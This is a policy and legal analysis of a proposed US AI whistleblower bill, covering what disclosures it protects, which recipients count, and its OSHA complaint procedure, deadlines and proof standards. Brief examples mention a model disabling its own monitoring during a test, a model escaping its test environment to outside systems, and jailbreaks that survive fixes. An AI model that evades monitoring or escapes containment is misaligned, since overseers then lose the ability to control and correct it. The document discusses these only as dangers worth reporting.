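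Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with an employer. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays them. As drafted, this is too broad, because a business customer with early access to a model would qualify and could claim that the end of its trial period was retaliation. Covering only people who test or audit models for safety would solve the problem without also covering customers.

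Congress has faced the same problem in government contracting, where an official may want a contractor to remove an employee. The federal contractor law generally bars contractors from retaliating, even at an official's request. According to congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026), Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate on 29 April 2026 to take up S. 874, a bill that would protect whistleblowers, including contractors, when a federal employee orders the retaliation.

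### Breaches of federal law

The bill mainly protects reports of an "AI violation", which has two parts. The first is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The words "committed during" may cover offences that have little to do with AI, such as falsified visa paperwork for an engineer who is building a model.

This part of the federal bill doesn't cover reports of state-law violations, even though most of the American rules written for frontier AI are state laws. Suppose an independent contractor in California reports that a lab has violated SB 53 by breaking its published safety framework. Neither Section 1102.5, which excludes contractors, nor this part of the bill would protect the contractor. To qualify under the bill, the contractor would have to show that the breach also involved a danger covered by its second part.

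Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of violations of state laws that relate to AI. They note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers civil servants, protects reports about violations of "any law, rule, or regulation", though they accept that their change would bring doctrinal complications. The Labor Department would decide only whether the worker reasonably believed the company had broken a state law, not whether it had. Opponents could object that the department has no business interpreting fifty states' AI laws, some of which Congress may soon override, but its limited role makes this worry exaggerated.

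### Reasonable belief

The bill protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or a security vulnerability, even if the worker is wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same test. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals from administrative law judges, explained the test in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). In that case, two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported that colleagues were falsifying data.

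The board held that a worker must sincerely believe the conduct is a violation, and that the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience in the same circumstances. The worker does not have to name the statute or prove every element of the offence. A report can also be protected before the violation happens, if the worker reasonably believes the violation is likely.

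Expertise could help or hurt AI staff. A security engineer may reasonably infer a theft from a pattern in the logs that would mean nothing to a newcomer, but a judge will also expect the engineer to have considered innocent explanations.

### Does the worker have to show two things?

The second part of the definition of "AI violation" sets the bill apart from most laws for private employees. It covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the bill the "gold standard" for federal AI whistleblower law because it protects people who disclose such dangers. Under this part of the definition, however, a danger alone does not qualify; there must also be a failure to respond to it appropriately.

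Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's words about responding to a danger, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They think these words would require a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to any measure it took, however cosmetic, and courts might need years to settle the meaning.

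They are right that the wording adds a second requirement, but they overstate the burden. Under the reasonable-belief test, the worker would not have to prove that the danger was real or that the response was inadequate, only that it was reasonable to believe both. The belief about the response is usually harder to support, since a tester may know the test results thoroughly but not know what the executives decided to do about them.

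In the case of the researcher whose lab released a model that could cripple critical infrastructure, the lab's lawyers would call the safeguards it added an appropriate response. The researcher could answer that the staff knew the safeguards were weak. That answer would be much stronger if a test showed that the same jailbreak still worked after the fix.

Reporting a danger promptly can weaken an employee's protection. If a tester finds a danger on Monday, tells a manager that afternoon and is fired on Tuesday, the report came before the company had failed to respond to anything. *Sylvester* might help a tester who had good reason to expect that managers would ignore the warning. It would do less for one who trusted them, although companies say they want that kind of report.

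Congress should delete the requirement that a report concern a poor response to a danger, or at least protect reports of the danger and reports of the poor response separately. The Whistleblower Protection Act and New York's section 740 both protect reports of danger without this requirement. If it were deleted, employees whose job is to find dangers could nearly always point to a recent protected disclosure if they were dismissed for poor work. But an employer can already defeat such a claim by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

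### When a danger is too speculative

Without those words, much would depend on the meaning of "substantial and specific danger". The phrase dates from the civil service reform of 1978. The Senate committee behind it explained that an engineer at a nuclear regulator who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would qualify, but an employee's general criticism that the Environmental Protection Agency was not doing enough for the environment would not.

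The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many civil servants' cases, said that judges assessing such a warning should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not count. Two years later the court applied this test and held that her statement about the accidents was protected.

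A danger need not be catastrophic to meet the standard, as Sayidali and colleagues also point out when they compare it with SB 53's. Traffic accidents were enough in Chambers's case because they were already happening and Chambers had identified a cause.

The researcher's report would probably pass, because the model is on sale, people routinely try to jailbreak new models, and the tests identify what it could attack. The company could still argue that the danger is speculative, since somebody would have to jailbreak the model before it did any harm.

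A memo warning that some future model may escape human control and kill everyone would probably not qualify for protection. The harm is grave, but it is distant and depends on systems nobody has built. Some signers of the "Right to Warn" letter were worried about this, and the bill might not protect them if they reported it in those terms. They would do better to report something a current model has done, such as disabling its own monitoring during a test, and to explain why the company's safeguards would not catch it in ordinary use.

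The bill may be slightly broader than these cases because it refers to a danger that AI "may pose". Labor Department judges could follow the civil service decisions but would not have to. Those decisions would offer little guidance on dangers to national security, which the civil service wording doesn't mention.

### Security lapses

The bill separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which is any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. This is the easiest category for a security engineer to use, because a worker need not show that anyone has tried to steal the technology, that the theft would endanger the public, or that the company responded badly.

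In practice, protecting a trivial report places little burden on a company, which may ignore the report and only has to refrain from punishing the person who made it. This is true even if, as a company might object, "could potentially" covers reports about every unlocked laptop.

The rest of the definition limits what it covers. The technology must match or exceed what people generally consider state of the art at the time, so a flaw that exposes only an older, weaker model does not count. Someone must also be able to *acquire* the technology. A weakness that let an intruder secretly corrupt a model without copying it would fall outside the definition. A model that escaped from its test environment on its own, as OpenAI's did when it reached Hugging Face's systems, might also fall outside it, because no person would have acquired the model. To report either problem, workers would need to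 rely on the bill's protection for reporting dangers, which has an extra condition about the company's response.

### Whom the worker may tell

The bill protects reports made outside the company to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects people who start, testify in or assist an official investigation.

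Sarbanes-Oxley refers to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, but the AI bill omits "Federal". A California prosecutor's office should therefore qualify as a recipient, although Gitau and colleagues would prefer that Congress explicitly list state regulators and attorneys general. It is less certain that the EU's AI Office would qualify. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that "any court" in a federal gun law meant only American courts, and a judge could read "agency" the same way.

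A less obvious gap is that reports to some federal officials may not be protected. Bullock reports that the White House has ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the federal contractor law may also leave out, sits within a standards institute that Bullock describes as non-regulatory. Neither the NSA nor the Center is clearly a regulatory or law enforcement agency. A researcher could therefore be confident of protection when sending results to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, yet risk losing it by sending the same results to the officials best able to understand them.

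The aviation law AIR21 avoids this difficulty by protecting workers who give information to the "Federal Government". The AI bill could use the same words.

Inside the company, workers may report to a supervisor or to anyone else working for the company who they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the problem. A worker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about which colleague to tell is still protected. It is debatable whether outside directors are "working for" the company, even though the "Right to Warn" signers wanted a channel to the board.

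The bill does not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague prepare a report, or who refuses an order they believe to be illegal. Federal civil servants have both protections, and Gitau and colleagues would extend them to AI workers. Protection for helping a colleague would matter in a small safety team, where one person may run the test and another write the memo.

### Going public as a last resort

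The bill's list of permitted recipients does not include the press. Some US laws do protect employees who go directly to the public, though Gitau and colleagues call this unprecedented in the United States. Chambers won protection for what she told a newspaper. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling air marshals' overnight missions despite a hijacking alert. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally protects a civil servant's disclosure to anyone, unless a statute specifically forbids it or the information is officially secret. The AI bill's drafters borrowed that law's standard of danger but limited who may receive a report.

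Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure in any of three situations:

- the worker has already reported through internal or external channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- the worker reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

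Proponents argue that protecting workers who take concerns to the public could substitute for heavier regulation, since companies could develop AI freely while insiders could still raise the alarm. Without this provision, a worker whose reports go nowhere must either stay quiet or speak publicly and lose all protection.

The argument is good, but the proposal is looser than it needs to be. The first condition would let someone go to a newspaper after telling only a manager, whereas under the EU directive, the worker should have tried a public authority first. The third requires doubts about either internal or external channels, not both, so it could apply to almost anyone who fears the company, even a worker with no reason to distrust the Attorney General.

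Publicity can also make a danger worse. More people will use a jailbreak that turns a model into a hacking tool if a newspaper prints it, and a published description of a hole in a lab's security helps thieves. A narrower clause would protect people who go public only if they had first gone to the government or the danger was too urgent for that. They would also have to leave out details that would help someone cause the harm. The clause should not cover disclosures of unpatched security lapses.

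### Trade secrets

Bullock and Arnold's worry about disgruntled employees and competitors is a stronger reason for caution about disclosures to the press than for narrowing what workers may tell the government. Federal agencies routinely handle trade secrets, and officials who improperly reveal them can go to prison. Secrets are less secure with Congress, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they reveal in a debate or hearing. In 1971, for example, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting.

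The bill leaves a gap in workers' protection because it covers only "lawful" acts and does not define the word. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". This exception does not cover disclosures about a dangerous model that breaks no law. The bill's definition of "AI violation" does not make such disclosures lawful, since it only determines which reports the bill protects and does not make the company's inaction illegal.

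A company could therefore argue that the researcher broke trade secret law by sending test results to a senator, so the report was not a lawful act and the bill does not apply. A court might well reject this argument, because accepting it would defeat much of the purpose of protecting reports of lawful dangers. The researcher would still have to consider that risk before sending anything. Adding a sentence to the bill that extends the immunity to every report the bill protects would remove the risk.

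### The competing federal texts

Congress also has two related texts to consider. The version that Grassley and Coons offered for the annual defence bill is Senate amendment 6115 in the Congressional Record. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cosponsors the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft from Obernolte's office.

| Text | Who is protected | What they may report | Who may receive it |
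|---|---|---|---|
| AI whistleblower bill (May 2025) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal violations; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company |
| Senate amendment 6115 (June 2026) | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the bill | Nearly the same as the bill |
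| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Same as the bill | Federal violations; perhaps dangers, through a cross-reference | Same as the bill |
| AIWI and CARMA proposals (July 2026) | Adds outside evaluators and others with access under a written agreement | Adds violations of state AI laws; drops the condition about the company's response | Adds state regulators and attorneys general, and the public under conditions |

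Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthens protection by extending it to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors.

The discussion draft differs most in what workers may report. It defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and has no category for security lapses. Its official summary, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, likewise mentions only violations of federal AI law. Bullock considers the section a serious defect because it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. He thinks it adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report illegality. That is true for employees, but contractors in California would gain some protection.

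A worker could argue that the draft does protect reports of danger. Besides AI violations, it covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which contains the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The company would reply that those paragraphs protect civil servants and applicants for government jobs, so nothing an AI worker discloses can fall "under" them. The worker could then say that this reading gives the cross-reference almost no effect, a result courts usually try to avoid. Either side could win, and workers should not have to risk their jobs on the outcome. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the section.

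The rest of the draft would partly make up for the omission. Like SB 53, it would require large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. Breaking that framework would violate federal law, so a worker could report it as an AI violation. This protection would depend on what the company had promised, and it would not help staff at smaller labs.

The draft would also require those developers to hire licensed auditors. An auditor who found that a developer's non-compliance posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days. But the draft copies the bill's definitions of worker and employer, so an individual auditor would face the same uncertainty as an outside evaluator if the developer retaliated over this required report.

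In exchange for the new federal duties, the draft would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses this phrase, so courts would have no firm precedent for its scope. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois are the most likely to be suspended. General laws, including section 1102.5 and section 740, would remain in force. A researcher in New York could still report a danger that breaks no law under section 740, while one in California would lose SB 53's limited protection and might get nothing equivalent from the draft.

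The amendment to the defence bill avoids that trade. To see whether it survived the negotiations between the two chambers, readers can check the year-end text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December 2026.

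## Filing a complaint under the aviation procedure

If Congress passed the AI whistleblower bill as written, a researcher whose lab fired them for reporting weak safeguards would have to take the case to the Labor Department before going to court, under a procedure the bill borrows from AIR21. The case can pass through an investigator, an administrative law judge, an appeals board and a federal appeals court, but missing one early deadline usually ends it.

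The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* sets the main deadlines, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003) contains the Labor Department's detailed rules. The AI bill incorporates only the statute, so the department would need to write separate rules for AI complaints, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley. It would probably make them similar to the aviation rules.

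### Filing

An airline worker has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with OSHA. Under the regulation, the 90 days start once the employer has made the decision and told the worker about it. If a lab tells a researcher on 1 March that their job will end on 31 March, the 90 days run from 1 March. The same rule helps a worker who discovers in October that a former manager blacklisted them in June, because nobody told them in June. An OSHA fact sheet also counts from the day the employee learns of the action.

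Each act of retaliation has its own filing deadline. If the lab demoted the researcher in November and dismissed them in March, a complaint filed in May is in time for the dismissal but too late for the demotion, although the demotion can still serve as evidence.

OSHA requires no particular form. The regulation calls for a written complaint with a full statement of what happened and when, but the fact sheet allows workers to call or visit a local office instead. Email is the safest choice because the complaint counts as filed on the date it is sent. Anyone may file on the worker's behalf.

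OSHA requires little in a complaint, but leaving something out can limit a later lawsuit. In *Wallace v. Tesoro* (2015), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Fifth Circuit held that a worker who later goes to court can sue only over matters that OSHA would reasonably have investigated based on the complaint. Some courts have also refused to let workers sue executives they had not named to OSHA. A researcher who complains only about being fired, and leaves out earlier threats, may be unable to add them later.

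### Notice and screening

OSHA then notifies the employer in writing of the allegations and the substance of the evidence. It removes details that would identify confidential informants, but the worker who complained gets no such protection. The employer has 20 days after receiving the notice to reply in writing or ask for a meeting.

Before investigating, OSHA checks whether the complaint, together with any interview of the worker, supports four points:

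- the worker made a protected report;
- the employer knew or suspected it;
- the employer took some unfavourable action against the worker;
- the circumstances suggest that the report contributed to that action.

Close timing normally satisfies the last point, so a worker fired two weeks after the report should pass, provided the report itself qualifies. OSHA also drops the case at this stage if the employer already has clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

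For an AI worker, the harder part may be explaining why the report qualifies. The investigator would have to judge whether a tester reasonably believed that a jailbroken model posed a substantial and specific danger. OSHA enforces laws on trucking, food safety and securities, among others, and few of its investigators will have read a model evaluation, so the complaint should explain in ordinary language what the test was, what the model did and who could get hurt.

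### Investigation and preliminary order

OSHA has 60 days from filing to investigate and issue written findings. If it is inclined to rule for the worker and order reinstatement, it must first show the employer the evidence, including witness statements with confidential sources removed. The employer then has ten business days to respond, present witnesses and make legal arguments. The regulation has no equivalent step for a worker whose complaint OSHA is about to reject.

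A merit finding means OSHA has reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. With the finding, OSHA issues a preliminary order that can require reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and payment of the worker's legal costs. OSHA will not order reinstatement at this stage if the employer establishes that the worker is a security risk. AI labs would surely make that argument against someone who had sent test results outside the company.

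Either side has 30 days from receiving the findings to object and request a hearing. An objection suspends the whole order except reinstatement, which takes effect immediately. If nobody objects, the findings become final and no court can review them.

### The hearing and the appeals

The administrative law judge hears the case afresh and must decide it on the merits. The judge cannot review OSHA's decision to dismiss a complaint without investigating, or send the case back for more work. A worker whose complaint was dismissed this way therefore still gets a hearing if they request one in time. OSHA may join the case as a party or file a brief.

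The hearing resembles a trial without a jury, but formal rules of evidence do not apply. The judge may speed up the case by limiting discovery, the process by which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. Tight limits tend to hurt the worker more, because the messages that show why a lab dismissed someone are usually on the lab's servers.

The losing side has ten business days from the date of the judge's decision to petition the Administrative Review Board. The petition must list every point in dispute, since the board ordinarily treats anything left out as abandoned. If the board does not accept the case within 30 days, the judge's decision becomes final. If it accepts the case, it upholds any finding of fact that substantial evidence supports. The Secretary of Labor may review the board's decisions.

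The statute requires a final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing. The regulation treats the hearing as ending ten business days after the judge's decision, so the time the judge spends writing doesn't count toward the 120 days. The department has thereby given itself more time than Congress seems to have intended. Neither text sets a number of days for the judge to hold the hearing or decide the case.

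After the final order, either side has 60 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals for the place where the retaliation happened or where the worker lived at the time. A party that did not first go to the board cannot appeal. If an employer disobeys an order, the Labor Department or the worker can sue to enforce it. Since 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also been able to fine the employer.

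A worker who files late will usually lose the case, but OSHA faces no particular consequence if it takes a year to finish a 60-day investigation. AIR21 lets people ask a court to order officials to carry out their mandatory duties, but that provision is in subsection (c), and the AI bill borrows only subsection (b). The bill deals with delay by letting the worker leave the administrative process.

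### Moving to federal court

An airline worker cannot move a pending case from the Labor Department to court. Judges rather than juries decide AIR21 claims, according to the National Law Review. The AI whistleblower bill instead follows Sarbanes-Oxley. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of filing, the worker, but not the employer, may take the case to a federal district court, where either party may have a jury. The worker loses this option if the delay is due to the worker's own bad faith, such as stalling the investigation until the 180 days have passed.

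The National Whistleblower Center (2025), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this provision critical. It argues that the move protects workers from the long delays of administrative cases and lets them put their case to members of the community instead of a single judge.

In a contested case, the worker will almost certainly have the option. OSHA has 60 days to investigate, the parties have 30 days to object, and the department has 120 days after the hearing to issue a final order. Those periods total 210 days, not counting the hearing, so the department could meet every deadline and still exceed the 180 days.

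But the case must still be open at that point. If OSHA rejects the researcher's complaint on day 60 and the researcher does nothing, the rejection becomes the department's final decision 30 days after the letter arrives, well before day 180, and the researcher can no longer go to court. A worker who plans to go to court therefore still has to object and ask for a hearing. The worker also has to take the case to court before the department issues a final order, because under the aviation statute only a court of appeals can review one.

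It is less clear how much of the case a worker could reargue in district court. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory* (2009), the Fourth Circuit let a worker who had lost before an administrative law judge start again in district court because the Labor Department's decision was not yet final. The court relied on Sarbanes-Oxley's express provision for "de novo review", meaning a new decision from the beginning. The AI bill omits those words, so an employer that had won before the judge could argue that the judge's findings bind the court. The bill's right to a jury is a good answer, since a jury would have little to do if the facts were already settled, but adding the missing words would avoid the argument.

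The House companion bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, has the same 180-day rule. The discussion draft from Obernolte's office also requires a complaint to the Labor Department before any lawsuit.

### Would a safety agency hear of the danger?

Under AIR21, OSHA must tell the FAA about every complaint, including the allegations and the substance of the evidence. The FAA may then ask for copies of everything the parties file, and may submit its own brief. So if an airline fires a mechanic for reporting cracked parts and the mechanic files a complaint, the FAA learns about the cracks and can ground the aircraft.

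The AI bill drops the notice to the FAA and names no agency to replace it. It directs the notice to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer". This list is more naturally read as replacing the old list of recipients, although a very literal reading of the borrowed text might still require OSHA to notify the FAA of AI complaints. There would also be no AI agency with the FAA's power to fine a company that defied an order.

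The change has some use because OSHA must notify the chief executive and the head of safety if the researcher names them, so neither can later say that the company's lawyers kept the complaint from them. Their personal liability is doubtful, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and executives rarely pay workers with their own money.

The Labor Department could restore the link to a safety agency by regulation. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require OSHA to notify the SEC of complaints, but the department's rules require OSHA to send the SEC a copy of the notice and allow the SEC to file briefs. For AI, the obvious recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it cannot order a company to withdraw a model. The center would need to handle the papers securely, since a complaint may describe a working jailbreak.

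A copy of a retaliation complaint would be a poor way to warn anyone about a safety problem. It might arrive three months after the dismissal, and if the company ignored the safety report without punishing anyone, there would be no complaint to copy. OSHA decides only whether the employer retaliated. Its order to "abate the violation" covers only the retaliation, so the model can stay on sale. The researcher should send the safety report separately to someone who can act on it.

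### The 90-day trap

Under the AI bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing in district court. The bill's generous time limits apply only to the lawsuit. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts, and never after ten years.

The bill sets no deadline of its own for that first complaint. It provides that the complaint "shall be governed by the rules and procedures" of section 42121(b), the part of AIR21 that contains the 90-day limit. The bill makes exceptions for the notice and the remedies, but not for the time to file, so the natural reading is that an AI worker has 90 days.

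Supporters of the bill have described only the longer time limits, not the 90-day one. The National Whistleblower Center says workers have "a minimum three years" to file a claim, and praises this for giving them time to find a new job before starting a public legal fight. A worker who relied on that figure could file two years too late. Gitau and colleagues list six years from the retaliation or three from discovery, "whichever is later", with a ten-year cap.

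A worker who filed late could reasonably argue that the AI bill sets no deadline for complaints to the Labor Department. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same "rules and procedures" but also states a filing deadline, which Congress would not have needed to do if the borrowed rules already supplied one. The railroad safety law weakens this argument because it lists its own filing deadline among the borrowed rules and procedures, which suggests that Congress regards a deadline as one of them. Judges are also reluctant to conclude that a claim has no time limit.

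OSHA would probably give AI workers 90 days to file the first complaint. The best evidence is its treatment of whistleblowers under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which the AI bill's enforcement section follows closely, including the notice to each person named, the move to court after 180 days, and the six-, three- and ten-year limits. Neither the Act nor the bill sets a separate deadline for the first complaint, and OSHA gives money-laundering whistleblowers 90 days.

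The six- and three-year limits seem to have come from Dodd-Frank, which lets whistleblowers sue in district court without going to the Labor Department. Under that law, the limits give a worker years to decide whether to sue. Once Congress attached them to a procedure that starts at the Labor Department, they mainly limited how long a worker could wait there before moving to court.

OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) lists the filing deadline and the rules for moving a case to court, or "kick-out", for each law OSHA enforces. Most of the relevant laws that use the aviation procedure allow twice as long to file as AIR21 does.

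| Law | Days to file | Source of the filing deadline | Move to court after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | 90 | Its own text | Not available |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 180 | Its own text | 180 days |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | 180 | Its own text | 210 days |
| MAP-21, on vehicle safety | 180 | Its own text | 210 days |
| Taxpayer First Act of 2019, on tax fraud | 180 | Its own text | 180 days |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | 90 | AIR21, by reference | 180 days |
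| AI whistleblower bill | Apparently 90 | AIR21, by reference | 180 days |

OSHA (2021) also lists a 180-day deadline for the consumer finance, consumer product and nuclear laws. The National Whistleblower Center says the AI bill follows the standard procedure of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Taxpayer First Act and the vehicle safety law. All three have a 180-day deadline that the AI bill lacks.

In 2010, Congress doubled the Sarbanes-Oxley filing deadline from 90 days to 180. Short deadlines have advantages, since memories fade and an employer can more easily reinstate someone before filling the job. Some environmental laws on OSHA's list allow only 30 days. But a dismissed AI researcher may spend the first two months negotiating severance and looking for a lawyer who understands both whistleblower law and the technology. Paul Somers, whose Dodd-Frank case the Supreme Court rejected in 2018, was in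 that court only because he had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline.

Labor Department judges sometimes excuse a late complaint, for instance when the worker filed it on time with the wrong agency or when the employer concealed important facts. Not knowing about the deadline is rarely enough.

Congress could fix the bill by adding one sentence that allows a worker to file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. It could copy such a sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley. The defence bill amendment may have the same omission and should be checked.

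### A worked calendar

Suppose the bill is law and the lab dismisses the researcher on 1 March. The researcher files on the last safe day, and OSHA takes all the time it is allowed. In the table, OSHA's notice reaches the lab on 1 June, and the findings arrive on the day OSHA issues them.

| Date | Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Dismissal | Lab | Starts the 90 days |
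| 30 May | Complaint to OSHA | Researcher | 90 days from the dismissal |
| 21 June | Reply to the notice | Lab | 20 days from receiving it |
| 29 July | Findings and any preliminary order | OSHA | 60 days from filing |
| 28 August | Objections and request for a hearing | Either side | 30 days from receiving the findings |
| No fixed date | Hearing and decision | Administrative law judge | None in days |
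| 27 November | First day to sue in district court | Researcher | After 180 days without a final decision |

If the researcher stays at the Labor Department instead, these steps follow the judge's decision:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Petition for review | Losing side | 10 business days from the decision |
| Decision whether to take the case | Administrative Review Board | 30 days from the petition |
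| Final order | Administrative Review Board | 120 days from the end of the hearing, as the regulation defines it |
| Appeal to a federal court of appeals | Losing side | 60 days from the final order |

A complaint filed on 31 May would be a day late. The bill lets an employee sue in district court if 180 days pass without a final decision, but only if the complaint met the aviation procedure's requirements. A court would therefore probably dismiss the researcher's lawsuit as well, even if the late complaint had gone undecided for 180 days.

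Waiting until May also delays the lawsuit. If the researcher filed on 8 March, a week after the dismissal, they could sue from 5 September. The complaint doesn't have to prove the case, so the researcher has little reason to delay it while gathering more evidence.

The deadline to sue is uncertain. On a strict reading of the bill, a lawsuit is barred once either the six-year or the three-year limit passes. The researcher knew the facts at once, so the right to move to court would expire three years after the dismissal, even if the Labor Department still had the case. Gitau and colleagues read the limit as "whichever is later," which would allow six years. Those words are not in the bill, but the ten-year cap supports this reading, because the cap would have no purpose if nobody could sue after six years. Until a court decides, the researcher should treat three years as the limit.

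### Compared with going straight to court

Congress could have let AI workers sue immediately, as Dodd-Frank whistleblowers can. New York's section 740 also allows immediate lawsuits, and gives workers two years to file and the right to a jury trial. A researcher in New York could use that law without contacting OSHA.

Sponsors have practical reasons to prefer the Labor Department. OSHA already enforces more than 20 whistleblower laws, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Advocates Call for Action on Loophole in Airline Safety Whistleblower Law*. A new law would therefore not require a new agency. Employers have dealt with the procedure for years, and it filters out weak complaints before they become expensive.

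The procedure also has advantages for workers. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer. A government investigator questions the employer, and a merit finding can put the worker back on the payroll long before any trial. If the department decides that a complaint was frivolous or in bad faith, it can make the worker pay at most $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees. Officials or a judge must also approve any settlement, which is usually not required in an ordinary lawsuit, so they can object to terms that would silence the worker.

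In return, the worker accepts a very short filing deadline and a wait of up to six months before reaching a jury. The case also starts in a department headed by a political appointee who can review its final decisions. That could worry a researcher whose report embarrassed a company with allies in the administration, though the researcher can avoid that review by moving the case to court.

For most workers, the bill's combination of a Labor Department complaint and a lawsuit is probably better than either route alone, if Congress fixes the filing deadline. The combination suits outside evaluators less well, because OSHA is used to disputes between workers and their own employers. Gitau and colleagues would let evaluators skip the Labor Department and sue in district court when the department's procedure is not appropriate. Congress could offer every AI worker that choice, but many would still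 want to start with OSHA, because a lawsuit against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is hard to pay for without a job.

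## Proving that the employer retaliated

To pass OSHA's first screening, a worker's complaint only has to support four points: the worker made a protected disclosure, the employer knew about it, the employer took an adverse action such as dismissal, and the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. At a hearing or trial, the worker must prove each point by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. The employer can defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure, but this requires clear and convincing evidence. Courts don't put a percentage on that standard, but the employer's account must be highly probable.

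It is easy for a researcher who emailed their manager to prove that the company knew who made the report. It is harder for someone who used an anonymous channel, because the company can say it did not know who wrote the report. That worker would need evidence that managers had guessed, such as messages in which they speculated about the author.

### The but-for test

Most employment claims are harder for the worker to prove. Someone who says a company fired them for complaining about race discrimination must prove that it would have kept them if they had not complained, though the complaint need not be the only cause of the firing. The Supreme Court set that rule in 2013, and it had adopted the same test for age discrimination in 2009.

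The aviation procedure makes the employer prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Suppose a judge finds that a safety report played some part in a researcher's dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab would have dismissed the researcher without it. The researcher would lose under the but-for test, because the report probably made no difference, but would win under the aviation procedure, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing. If the judge put the chance at 95%, the lab would probably win under either test. The choice of test matters most when the employer had a genuine reason to dismiss someone but might not have acted on it without the report.

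Anand, Karlan, Stulberg and colleagues (2025), lawyers for a dismissed bank employee, trace the test's history in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Before 1989, federal civil servants had to prove that their report was a "significant", "motivating", "substantial" or "predominant" factor in the decision against them. Congress thought this burden excessive and substituted "a contributing factor" in the Whistleblower Protection Act. The act's official explanatory statement defined the phrase as any factor that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision", alone or with other factors. Congress copied the test into AIR21 in 2000. Gitau and colleagues, who criticise much else in the AI whistleblower bill, call its use of this test best practice.

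### *Palmer*: when the employer's reasons count

For a time, the Labor Department's judges disagreed about when to consider an employer's explanation. In *Fordham v. Fannie Mae* (2014), a panel of the Administrative Review Board told judges to ignore the explanation when deciding whether a report had contributed to the punishment. They could consider it only as part of the employer's defence, where it had to be clear and convincing. The full board reversed this in *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway/Illinois Central Railroad Company* (2016).

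Kenneth Palmer, a conductor, failed to align a railway switch in May 2013, and equipment ran through it. He admitted the mistake, and his union representative was negotiating a deal under which he would accept a punishment, such as a suspension, without a formal hearing. Three weeks after the mistake, Palmer injured his arm at work and reported the injury. Railroad law protects such reports. The assistant superintendent asked if he was sure he wanted to report it. The railroad then withdrew the possible deal and dismissed him on 8 July.

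An administrative law judge followed *Fordham* and ruled for Palmer. The board sent the case back for the judge to consider all the evidence, relying on the statute's wording. To get an investigation, a worker needs only a "prima facie showing", meaning evidence that would support the claim if nobody answered it. At a hearing, the worker must "demonstrate" that the report contributed to the employer's action. The statute uses the same verb for the employer's defence, where everyone agrees that it means "prove". A judge also has to hear the employer's version to decide fairly whether the report contributed.

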